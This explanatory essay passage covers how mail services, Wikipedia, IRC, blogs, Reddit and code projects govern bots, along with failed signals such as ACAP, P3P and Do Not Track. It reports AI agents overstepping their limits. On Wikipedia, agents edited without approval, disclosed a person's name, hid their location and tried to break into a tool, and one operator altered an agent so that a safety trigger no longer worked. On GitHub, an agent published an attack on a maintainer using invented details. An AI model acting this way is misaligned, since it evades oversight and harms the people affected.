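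Percentage limits are also harsh on small senders. Google's 0.3% ceiling applies to everyone, and a club that sends 300 messages a day would exceed it with one complaint. Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, according to its FAQ, so the club may not get any.

A receiver's mistakes are hard for outsiders to trace. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a customer who forwarded mail from a personal domain to Outlook.com reported buying event tickets and never receiving the message needed to open them. The customer blamed the new rules but could not confirm that they were the cause. In a notice to senders, Microsoft said it was investigating a problem that might be causing it to reject some addresses at higher rates. These cases illustrate how such failures happen but don't establish how common they are, and there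 is no good count of small operators who gave up running their own servers.

The damage to mailing lists is better documented. About ten years ago, large consumer mail services began publishing `p=reject`, and other receivers started rejecting messages that those services' users posted to lists, because the messages failed DMARC. Some list programs took the rejections as a sign that subscribers' addresses no longer worked, and removed those subscribers. Herr and Levine write that all mailing-list software has since adopted workarounds, such as replacing the author's address in the "From" line with the list's own. Engineers have spent a decade looking for a better method, but none has become widely used.

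Under the DMARC standard, receivers should not reject a message solely because of `p=reject`, and domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish that policy. But no one can refuse Gmail's mail to make Google comply without cutting off their own users. Herr and Levine report that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider the effect on their users, and they doubt that any advice in the standard will change this.

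## Wikipedia: approval before a bot may edit

People who run bots on the English Wikipedia are supposed to get approval from its volunteer editors for each task before the bot starts on it. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, by contrast, judge mail as it arrives and don't require senders to get permission first. Wikipedia's software doesn't enforce the approval rule, since a program can open an account and edit just as a person can. The rule has still lasted for more than twenty years, though some AI agents have recently edited without approval.

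### From Rambot to the Bot Approvals Group

In October 2002 Derek Ramsey, a Wikipedia editor, used a bot called Rambot to turn US census data into short articles about American towns. It created around 30,000 of them, and most of Wikipedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties began this way.

Some editors objected to the bot-written articles because they were nearly identical and swamped "recent changes", the page where volunteers check new edits. Anyone who clicked the link for a random article was likely to get one about a small American town. But the articles were useful starting points, so editors set conditions for bots instead of banning them. An operator had to show that a bot was harmless, useful and sparing in its use of the servers, and all three conditions are still in the policy. Wikipedia's programmers also created a "bot flag", a setting that hides an account's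 edits from the normal view of recent changes.

By 2007 a committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, was deciding requests, and some editors questioned its authority. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) reports that an editor, Durin, nominated the group's page for deletion in May 2007, arguing that the group seemed to have created "a rather massive bureaucracy for itself". The page survived, with a suggestion that the group might need reform. The group then tried letting anyone with suitable experience join, but the trial ended in February 2008 after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that didn't follow the rules. Candidates now have to advertise their application on several noticeboards and wait seven days for other editors to discuss it.

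### How an operator gets approval

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy covers every bot that edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts. Suppose Dana, an experienced editor, wants a bot to add the month to "citation needed" tags so that other editors can find the oldest ones.

1. Dana creates a separate account with a name ending in "Bot". Its user page identifies Dana's own account as the operator.
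2. Dana posts a public request that describes the task precisely, including how often the bot will run, how fast, and whether anyone will supervise it.
3. Dana shows that other editors want the task done, usually by linking to a discussion. Agreement among a few people on a quiet page may not be enough, because such agreements have often caused trouble once more editors heard about them.
4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group allows a short trial of, say, 50 edits. Dana checks the edits and repairs any mistakes.
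5. Other editors comment on the trial, and a group member approves or declines the task.
6. A bureaucrat, a volunteer who can change what an account is allowed to do, gives the bot its flag.

The approval covers only this task. Dana can fix bugs without asking again, but a completely new task usually needs a new request. Headbomb, an editor quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving licence, since the group can take it away and it doesn't entitle anyone to speed.

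Group members can skip the trial if the task is simple and they trust the operator, or they can ask for a longer one. A draft of the rule, archived from the bot policy's talk page in *Bot policy/Archive 22*, suggested a trial of about a month for tasks that editors did not yet widely accept. It also suggested linking to the request in the note attached to each edit.

Some tasks are very hard to get approved. An unsupervised bot should not correct spelling, because it might "correct" an old quotation or an unusual surname. The operator would have to show that the bot would make no such mistakes, or persuade the community to accept a certain rate of them. Creating articles on a large scale also needs approval. Editors never fixed a threshold, but nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50", and Rambot created at least 600 times that many.

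### What the operator has to do afterwards

Operators remain responsible for everything their bots do and must repair any damage. They must answer questions politely and promptly, normally on Wikipedia itself, so that people can complain without opening an account elsewhere. Operators don't have to give their legal names. A pseudonymous account with a long editing history is enough, because other editors can contact its owner, judge its record and block it.

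Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission. At that rate, Rambot could have created its 30,000 articles in 25 hours, so the limit does not by itself give people time to check the work. Under the policy, operators should therefore also run bots slowly enough for others to review their edits, except when a task is urgent, such as removing vandalism.

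Operators can also have their bots slow down when Wikipedia's servers are busy. Wikipedia keeps several copies of its database, and these fall behind when too many changes arrive at once. If a bot adds `maxlag=5` to a request, the server refuses the request whenever the copies are more than five seconds behind, and the bot waits before trying again. A `Crawl-delay` line in robots.txt, by contrast, specifies a fixed wait regardless of how busy the servers are.

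An editor can ask bots not to edit a page by adding a template, a short piece of code such as `{{bots|deny=DateBot}}`. Like a line in robots.txt, the template works only if the bot looks for it. The policy recommends that bots that edit many pages obey the template, but does not require every bot to do so.

The template came out of a dispute that the ethnographer R. Stuart Geiger has documented. In December 2006, a bot called HagermanBot began adding authors' signatures to unsigned comments. The Bot Approvals Group had approved it, and Wikipedia's guidelines already asked people to sign, but some editors disliked having a program sign for them. The bot's operator gave them a way to opt out, and editors then developed the general template for refusing bots.

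Many bots also have a stop button, though this is optional too. A bot might read a particular page before each edit and stop if someone has changed its text from "on" to "off". If a bot has no button, or its operator doesn't respond, an editor can ask an administrator to block the account.

Any administrator can block a bot immediately, without consulting the Bot Approvals Group. The grounds include running without approval, going beyond the approved task, and editing while logged out. If an administrator suspects that an account is running an unapproved bot, the recommended block is indefinite but allows the operator to edit from another account. Operators can use the bots' noticeboard to ask for an approval to be reconsidered.

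### What happened when ClueBot NG stopped

ClueBot NG uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for between a few days and a few weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as natural experiments and found that the time taken to undo an edit almost doubled when the bot was down.

Geiger and Halfaker found that when ClueBot NG was down, people and other programs eventually undid the bad edits, but far more slowly. ClueBot NG therefore mainly reduced the time that readers were exposed to vandalism. Its operators did not time the breakdowns to suit the researchers, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of busy and quiet months. Volunteers had also come to depend on bots to deal with vandals. Around 2010, bots made about half of all edits to the page where editors report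 vandals to administrators.

This helps explain why Wikipedia's editors, who needed some of the bots, kept a demanding approval process when a ban would have been simpler. The study doesn't show that approval makes bots behave well, because it included no unapproved bots for comparison.

### Do approved bots fight each other?

A process that checks one task at a time could still approve two bots that undo each other's work. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova and colleagues looked for this by counting reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, over ten years in 13 language editions. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human editor reverted other humans about three times. They concluded that bots could conflict even when all were meant to help.

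*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a summary of the dispute by the research group GroupLens, mentions news reports of bot wars. But a raw count of reverts includes a lot of routine maintenance, and bots edit far more than people do.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) began their reply with a parody of the alarming interpretation. In a draft Halfaker posted, a bot called Addbot goes on a 20-day "rampage" and reverts 146,614 contributions by other bots. Each Wikipedia article used to carry its own list of links to its versions in other languages, and dozens of bots kept these lists up to date. Addbot deleted the lists because they were no longer needed after Wikipedia moved the links to a shared database called Wikidata.

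Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the bot reverts by what the bots were doing. The table shows their results for articles on the English Wikipedia, from *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*.

| Type of revert | Share | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Links between languages | 49% | A bot removes or updates a link that another bot added |
| Double redirects | 45% | A bot changes a forwarding page after someone renames an article |
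| Identified bot fights | 1.39% | Two bots repeatedly undo each other's work |
| Unclassified | 1.07% | Unknown |

Fixing double redirects can produce a revert without any disagreement. Suppose an editor renames an article from "Bombay" to "Mumbai" and leaves a forwarding page at the old title. If someone later renames "Mumbai" to "Mumbai, India", a bot updates the forwarding page to point to the new title. If the article then moves back to "Mumbai", another bot restores the forwarding page's earlier text. That edit is counted as a revert, even though both bots did their jobs.

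The researchers acknowledged that they had probably missed some fights. But even a generous count of fights, which includes unclassified reverts and those with the word "revert" in the editor's note, comes to only 3.5% of bot reverts in articles across all the languages they studied. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, so he had some reason to want a reassuring answer. Still, sorting the reverts by what the bots changed is more informative than just counting them. The approval process appears to have prevented most lasting conflicts, or at least not to have produced many.

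### Why operators ask first

An operator gains little by skipping approval. Suppose Dana's bot has 10,000 tags to update. At 20 edits a minute, the approved bot finishes in 8 hours and 20 minutes. If Dana runs it without approval and an administrator blocks it after ten minutes, it has made 200 edits. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so another editor can easily undo all 200. Dana then loses the work and some of the reputation needed to get a later request approved.

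Other hosts are in a weaker position because they can't undo a crawler's copying, and people who report spam have already seen the advertisement. Wikipedia's public record also links every edit to an account or network address, so anyone can review what a bot has done.

The flag gives operators another reason to apply, because it relaxes some of the software's limits and keeps thousands of small edits from irritating people who watch recent changes. Most operators also want to improve Wikipedia and are already known there, much as the first crawler authors knew each other. No study separates these reasons. Quick blocks and easy repairs probably matter most for operators who don't care about their reputation, and the flag for those with a lot of editing to do.

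All of this depends on someone noticing the bot. For most of Wikipedia's history this was fairly easy, because operators used bots to edit faster than people could. The policy also covers "bot-like" editing, so if an account makes careless changes at high speed, an administrator can stop it without proving whether a program or a person made them.

The approval policy sets no deadline for a decision, and reviewers close some requests as expired when the discussion stops. The reviewers are unpaid and need to understand both programming and Wikipedia's rules. An operator with a small, obviously useful task may find it easier to run the bot without approval. Nobody knows how many do, because a bot that edits slowly and makes few mistakes may never be noticed.

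### The Swedish edition and Lsjbot

Each language edition sets its own bot rules, and some have been much more willing than others to let bots write articles. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish academic, built Lsjbot, which turned databases of species and places into short articles. By 2013 it had created a million articles across several editions, including the Swedish one.

In a language with fewer volunteers, a bot could write articles about thousands of beetles and lakes that nobody was going to cover by hand. But those volunteers then had to maintain the articles, and errors in a database could spread to many pages. The Swedish edition peaked at more than 3.7 million articles around 2018 and now has about 2.6 million, because editors deleted large numbers of Lsjbot's articles. Johansson had followed the rules and run the bot with the Swedish community's permission, but the community later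 found it hard to maintain so many articles.

### AI agents that didn't ask

By 2025, English Wikipedia's volunteers were struggling with people who pasted in chatbot text. That August they let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes. A few months later they had to deal with AI agents that opened accounts and edited on their own.

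The best-documented case is TomWikiAssist, an agent that used Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without constant supervision. *TomWikiAssist*, an article in the newsletter The Wikipedian, says the agent began editing in the first week of March 2026. It wrote several new articles, including "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to its blog, which is quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and raised the matter on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI agent and added a notice to its user page.

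One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account and, less than a week later, asked about its purpose on its talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still write. The agent answered at length and gave what it said was its operator's full name. When an editor posted the string again, it no longer worked, and changes in the agent's published code suggested that the operator had altered the agent since the first attempt. The agent then posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and it lost access to the talk page.

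According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that it had not applied for approval and that the block was "fair". It also wrote that it had been editing for weeks before anyone objected, but by The Wikipedian's dates, volunteers caught it within days.

The bot policy worked here in that an administrator could block the account without waiting for a new rule about AI. The operator would also have had difficulty getting approval, because writing an article requires constant judgement about context, and under the policy operators should not leave that to an unsupervised bot. But the main reward for applying is a bot flag, which is of little use to the operator of an agent that writes a few articles a week.

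The agent's disclosure of a name was also a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal each other's identities and nobody on the talk page could tell whether the name was correct. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later identified the operator as the chief technology officer of Covexent. If the operator had applied for approval, editors would have had an account to contact and would not have needed a legal name.

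Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that grew to more than 140 comments. Some thought the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can edit at a human pace, so it may not show the signs that used to identify bots. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its location by sending its traffic through home internet connections. It stopped editing without arguing, and an administrator blocked it.

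That month the community adopted a stricter rule on AI text. It prohibits using AI to write or rewrite article content, except for translation and for suggesting improvements to an editor's own writing. The old guideline had prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, warning that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

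The guideline applies to text whether a person or an agent submits it, so editors don't have to prove that an account belongs to an agent before removing what it wrote. In June Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). In August editors extended quick deletion to all "unambiguously LLM-generated pages" (LLM stands for large language model). *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) notes that it remained unclear how this would apply to computer code.

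These rules cover text that readers might see. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed a different kind of activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had edited the foundation's wikis without the disclosure and approval that bots need, and had tried to break into a note-taking tool. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

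Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", pages where people can practise, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). Wikipedia's bot policy allows operators to make a very small number of test edits there without approval, so some of these edits might have been acceptable from an operator openly testing a bot. A few more serious edits changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes the agents were trying to use to fetch data from other sites. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems.

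The sandbox exception is meant for operators who want to test a bot before using it to edit Wikipedia. These agents seem to have been using Wikipedia's tools for unrelated work, so they had no reason to apply for approval or build a record of good edits. The Foundation also complained about the effort it took to find the edits and work out who was responsible.

Wikipedia has many volunteers watching for strange edits, which smaller wikis may lack. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

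## Chat networks, forums and code repositories

Wikipedia's bot policy covers a whole encyclopedia, but the rules on chat networks, forums and code repositories are more local. Whoever runs each one writes its bot rules and removes bots that break them, without needing anyone else's agreement. A bot that one host allows may therefore break another's rules, even if both use the same software.

### Channel bots on IRC

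IRC, the chat system with the NOTICE rule against automatic replies, has no central owner. Volunteers run its servers, which link into separate networks. IRC operators, who are in charge of the servers, can disconnect anyone. Channel operators are ordinary users who control a single chat room and can eject people from it.

In the early 1990s, users could easily lose control of a channel. If its last channel operator disconnected, nobody could take over until everyone had left and the channel was started again. Attackers could also exploit a "netsplit", a break in the connection between servers, to gain operator status and lock out the regular users. A bot that stayed connected could keep control of the channel for them. *The Zombie Roundup* dates Eggdrop, one of the first such bots, to 1993. According to *IRC Bots*, Eggdrops were common in almost all large channels on networks that had no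 way to register a channel. Other people wrote bots to seize channels or flood their users, and the two sides used their bots against each other.

*La co-construction d'un dispositif sociotechnique de communication* (Latzko-Toth, 2010), a doctoral thesis based on mailing-list archives and interviews, describes how two networks responded. EFnet accepted only bots that belonged to IRC operators. Its operators believed nobody could own a channel, so they saw no legitimate reason for an ordinary user's bot to guard one.

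Undernet, a newer network, let ordinary users run bots that caused no trouble. Critics warned that bots led to fights over channels. Most administrators replied that owners were to blame for what their bots did, and that writing a bot was a good way to learn programming. Undernet also needed to attract users from EFnet. Each server set its own policy, and most administrators didn't want operators removing bots from other people's servers unless the bots were disrupting the network.

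Latzko-Toth reconstructs an informal "botiquette" from these policies. Owners had to understand their bot's code and keep it under control. A bot had to identify itself as a bot and give a way to trace the person responsible. It could speak only in private and in reply to a request. If an IRC operator disconnected it, it was not supposed to reconnect by itself. No single document set out these rules for the whole network, and administrators did not agree on all of them.

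People didn't always agree on what a bot was, either. In *Common bot confusion*, a page for users of an IRCnet server, Karzan judged a program by what it did. An Eggdrop that quietly gave people operator status on request was acceptable and not necessarily a bot. If it began ejecting people automatically, it was a bot and was abusing the server. Users who lost access often protested that they had only added a script to their chat program, but Karzan did not accept this distinction between scripts and bots.

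Some networks also require registration. ICQ-Chat's *Network Bot policy* tells owners to register both themselves and their bot, with an email address that works. Someone who wanted to run the same bot in four places would have found four sets of conditions:

| Host | Conditions for an ordinary user's bot |
|---|---|
| EFnet | Not accepted |
| Undernet | Follow the server's own policy and don't disrupt the network |
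| Karzan's IRCnet server | Don't eject people or remove their operator status automatically |
| ICQ-Chat | Register the bot and its owner, and follow the same conduct rules as people |

### How some bots became "services"

Operators were more willing to accept bots that they had approved and that were useful to everyone. Latzko-Toth traces how they came to treat such bots as a separate category, called services. An early example was NickServ, which Armin Gruner, a student in Munich, created in June 1990 with help from two friends. It recorded who normally used each nickname. If someone used a registered nickname from an unfamiliar account, NickServ sent them a warning but could not make them give the nickname up.

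On the night of 2 May 1991, an operator named Bill Wisner, tired of seeing the warning, cut NickServ's server off from the network and took its name himself. At least one other person briefly used the name too. NickServ was meant to discourage impersonation, but users had no way to check that they were talking to the real one, so they could now send their passwords to an impostor.

Gruner withdrew NickServ. Another operator polled users, and 70 of the 72 who replied wanted it back. People who missed NickServ had more reason to reply, so the poll shows only that it had loyal users. NickServ returned after about two weeks, and users later had to include its server's name when they sent it a command, which made it harder to impersonate. Opponents still argued that nobody could own a nickname, because names were limited to nine characters and there weren't enough good ones for everyone. NickServ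 shut down permanently in April 1994.

In 1993, Undernet's operators introduced Uworld, a bot that could change a channel's settings from outside, and used it to reopen channels that attackers had locked. Several administrators had strongly opposed it because it relied on a server with powers that ordinary servers lacked. The operators voted to give all IRC operators access, but each had to state a reason, and the bot recorded every use.

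IRC users argued about whether bots worked and how they ought to behave. *The socialization of early Internet bots* (Latzko-Toth, 2017) suggests that the bots' apparent autonomy and use of human language encouraged people to treat them as "moral" objects and social agents.

### Comment spam and nofollow

Blogs had a harder problem, because the operators of comment-spam bots didn't want to belong to the community. Search engines ranked a page partly by the links pointing to it, so a link in a blog comment could raise a site's ranking even if no reader clicked it. Bots posted these links on huge numbers of blogs.

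In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed to give no ranking credit to links marked `nofollow`, and blogging software began to add the mark to links in comments:

```
<a href="https://pills.example/" rel="nofollow">cheap pills</a>
```

All the major search engines had adopted the `nofollow` rule, but the spammers had not agreed to follow it. Suppose a bot posts a link on 100,000 blogs and 90% of them use `nofollow`. The links on the other 10,000 still count, and some readers may click the rest. Posting takes so little effort that the spammer has no reason to check which blogs use the mark. Meanwhile, honest commenters lost ranking credit for useful links.

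Blog owners therefore still needed filters, approval queues and puzzles that were hard for bots. In 2019 Google announced that it would start treating `nofollow` as a hint when ranking pages.

### Reddit's moderators and its API

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits, each with volunteer moderators who set their own rules. Bot authors shared informal guidelines, called "bottiquette", about avoiding spam and respecting moderators' wishes. Reddit also asked bot authors to put their username in the bot's user-agent string, which gave the company someone to contact.

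A moderator's ban covers only that moderator's subreddit, so a spam bot can move to another. BotDefense, a volunteer project, tried to fix this by keeping a shared list of malicious bots, much like an email blocklist, and banning them from thousands of participating subreddits.

In July 2023, Reddit began charging heavy users of its API, the interface through which programs read and post. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Most programs could make 100 requests a minute for free, which was enough for many small bots, and Reddit promised exemptions for moderation tools. But the charges put several popular apps out of business. In the dispute that followed, BotDefense's volunteers shut down their bot, even though it could use the API for free, because they no longer trusted Reddit enough to keep working for it.

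Moderators also have trouble spotting bots that write like people. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months, against the forum's rules. In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label accounts that openly use automation, and would check that a person is behind accounts that behave suspiciously.

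### What code projects ask of AI agents

Open-source software projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, usually through "pull requests" on sites such as GitHub. AI tools have made these proposals much quicker to write, but the project's maintainers, often volunteers, still have to review each one.

Software projects have set different rules for AI-assisted contributions. In 2025 QEMU, which makes software for emulating computers, decided to refuse AI-generated code because of doubts about copyright. The Linux project Fedora decided to accept AI-assisted work if contributors disclosed it and took responsibility for it. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, requires that a person be able to show they understand any new code. Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that they adopted this rule because of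 a surge in poor AI-assisted contributions.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to send matplotlib a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had spent longer describing and testing the task than he would have needed to do it himself, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He closed the agent's pull request.

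The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name. The agent had searched his coding history and looked for personal information, and it accused him of prejudice and insecurity, partly using invented details. It later apologised, but the post stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. The maintainers later decided that the improvement varied too much between machines to be worth including, whoever had written it.

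### What is known about the agent's operator

The operator came forward anonymously later that month, and their name is still not public. In the account Shambaugh quotes, they call the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did.

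The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule its own work and blog about it. They say they usually sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it suggest they left out a "not". After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. They left it running for six days after the attack.

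The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", included an instruction not to back down when it was right, and encouraged swearing and strong opinions. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included a rule against being an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

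Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence for the first explanation comes from GitHub records, where Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it unlikely that a person did all the work by hand, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any point.

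The personality file is weaker evidence. The agent's blog carried a nearly identical copy, but the operator could also post there, so the second copy isn't independent confirmation. Without the agent's full logs, nobody outside can check the operator's story. The operator's responsibility is clearer than whether the agent acted on its own, because the operator says they told the agent not to consult them, gave it public accounts and kept it running after it had caused harm.

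### What a local ban can't do

Matplotlib's rules protected beginners' chance to learn from easy tasks, which a general standard for bots would probably have missed. Local rules also let hosts try different approaches. IRC users who disliked EFnet's policy could switch to Undernet by typing a command.

Operators have to learn a new set of rules for every host. An AI agent could reduce that work because it can read rules written for people. Shambaugh wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun mostly for future agents that might read the page, hoping to teach them how to contribute usefully. MJ Rathbun apologised in the same discussion, but nothing makes a later agent read the page or follow its advice.

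Matplotlib's refusal also had no effect elsewhere. The agent went on sending code to other projects, and each had to decide for itself how to respond. GitHub could have closed the account, but an operator can give the same agent a new name and account. IRC servers sometimes banned everyone who connected from a persistent offender's site, including people who had done nothing wrong.

Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that would identify AI agents, make them traceable to their owners and hold operators liable. A single project can't check an operator's name any better than Wikipedia's editors could with TomWikiAssist. The GitHub account was inactive by the time he published the operator's story. He had found clues to the operator's location but didn't share them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

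## Signals that recipients did not honour

A standard signal that programs can read saves operators from learning each host's rules separately, as robots.txt did for crawlers. Publishers, privacy engineers and browser makers wrote long specifications for three more signals of this kind. All three failed because they needed the cooperation of companies that mostly withheld it.

| Signal | Who sends it | Who has to cooperate | What cooperating costs them |
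|---|---|---|---|
| P3P, from 2002 | Websites | The same websites, by describing their practices truthfully | Cookies that browsers would then block |
| ACAP, from 2007 | Publishers | Search engines | Some control over what they list and show |
| Do Not Track, from 2011 | People's browsers | Websites and advertising companies | Data for targeted advertising |

### ACAP: publishers' terms for search engines

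In September 2006, European newspaper and publishing groups began work on the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP). According to Search Engine Land's *ACAP Launches, Robots.txt 2.0 For Blocking Search Engines?*, they felt Google was using their content without proper permission and wanted something more flexible than robots.txt. They launched ACAP in New York in November 2007, after a year-long pilot.

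A publisher can use robots.txt to ask a crawler not to fetch a page. ACAP also covered what a search engine did with the page afterwards. *Publishers punt new web crawler blocking standards* (The Register, 2007) describes how publishers could limit how long a search engine kept an article in its index and how much of it a news aggregator displayed. A newspaper might let search engines list an article for seven days and show only its first 50 words. The search engine would have to store those terms with the article, check them before each display, and remove the article after seven days.

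The French search engine Exalead tested the Automated Content Access Protocol, according to MediaPost, but none of the major search engines supported it. That left site owners with little reason to use it, and "Why bother?" was the reaction in Search Engine Roundtable's *Will Webmasters Adopt The New Robots.txt Proposal (Automated Content Access Protocol)?* (2007).

In March 2008 Rob Jonas of Google told a media conference that people at the company generally thought robots.txt "provides everything most publishers need to do". Publishers replied that they "know what they need, and they need ACAP" (Bizcommunity, *ACAP responds to Google*, 2008). The World Association of Newspapers, which led the ACAP project, accused Google of acting in "its own commercial self-interest". Days later the association welcomed a statement by Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, supporting ACAP's aim (Poynter,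 2008). Google still didn't adopt ACAP, citing technical difficulties (Seybold Report, *Google Claims Technical Difficulties Hinder ACAP Adoption*, 2008). Microsoft and Yahoo also declined to adopt it.

The technical objection may have had some merit. Even a blogger who was optimistic about the idea called the specification "strange" in The Laboratorium's *Automated Content Access Problems* (2007). But the same three companies had agreed on sitemaps, which helped them find pages, whereas ACAP would have restricted their use of pages they could already fetch. A publisher who objected could still block Google with robots.txt, but would lose the visitors Google sent.

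### P3P: policies written to get past a browser

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and receives back with later requests. An advertising company with adverts on many websites can set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie, and recognise the same browser on all of them. Websites explain such practices in privacy policies, which few people read. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013), Lorrie Cranor, who chaired the group that specified P3P, describes these policies as long, complicated and full of jargon.

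The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 to let browsers read privacy policies on users' behalf. A site posts a full policy in a machine-readable format and can send a compact version with its cookies. The compact version is a string of short codes, such as `TEL` for telemarketing or `NID` for collecting no identifying data.

Microsoft gave websites a reason to send these codes. Versions 6 to 8 of its Internet Explorer used them to decide which cookies to accept, and most people never changed the default setting. But the browser checked only for combinations of codes that it treated as unacceptable. It ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check that the required ones were there.

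| What an advertiser sends with a third-party cookie | What Internet Explorer does by default |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Rejects the cookie |
| A policy admitting that it collects identifying data and offers no choice | Rejects the cookie |
| A policy claiming to offer a choice, whether true or not | Accepts the cookie |
| The single made-up code `AMZN` | Accepts the cookie |

An honest company could therefore do worse than one that sent nonsense. Amazon sent `AMZN`. Facebook's compact policy was `HONK` in 2009 and `DSP LAW` in 2010, which means only that the law will settle disputes.

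These examples come from *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010), a Carnegie Mellon University study that collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to look for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. It found errors in 11,176 of the policies, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default setting let the cookies through for 98% of the faulty policies.

A few large hosts inflate that figure: six domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. When the researchers grouped the sites by domain, the error rate fell to 24%. But their software could not detect false statements in the correct format. One blog post recommended a well-formed policy that would get a cookie past "any privacy setting", and 4,360 of the sites used it. The researchers checked 30 of these by hand. They could find no ordinary privacy policy on half of them, and none of the policies on the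 rest properly matched the codes.

Some of the people who ran these sites probably meant no harm and may only have wanted their pages to work. Microsoft's support site recommended the invalid policy `CAO PSA OUR` as a workaround for a browser problem affecting pages built from frames, and 2,756 sites in the sample used it.

Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had not taken action against anyone for publishing a false one. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never built in support for P3P, and it is now obsolete.

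### Do Not Track: what "track" means, and who chose it

When a user turns on Do Not Track, the browser adds the line `DNT: 1` to its requests, asking websites and the advertising companies on their pages not to track that person. Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google followed in November 2012, according to LWN. A W3C working group started writing the standard in September 2011.

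A browser maker spends almost nothing to send the Do Not Track signal, but a website or advertising company could lose money by obeying it. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) points out that many news outlets depend on advertising revenue.

The final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across "multiple distinct contexts", and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is roughly everything one company controls. An advertising company is therefore tracking someone if it combines their visits to a newspaper's site with their visits to a medical site, but the newspaper is not tracking them if it records which of its own articles they read and keeps that record to itself.

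That definition doesn't specify what the advertising company has to do. The company could keep recording visits but stop using them to choose adverts, or it could stop recording them altogether, perhaps with exceptions for detecting fraud. The working group left such requirements out of the specification and put them in a separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which companies could choose whether to follow.

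The two sides never settled the matter. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, left the working group in 2013 after two years of talks. Softpedia's *Do Not Track Is Dead as Ad Industry Group Quits Talk* reports that several privacy advocates had already left.

They also disagreed about the default setting. On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user turned it off. One of its vice presidents, quoted by eWeek, said the company wanted to make browsing "private by default". The IAB, the advertising industry's main trade body, called this "a step backwards in consumer choice" in *“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012). According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, the Alliance said its members had agreed at a White House event in February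 to honour the signal only if browsers did not send it by default.

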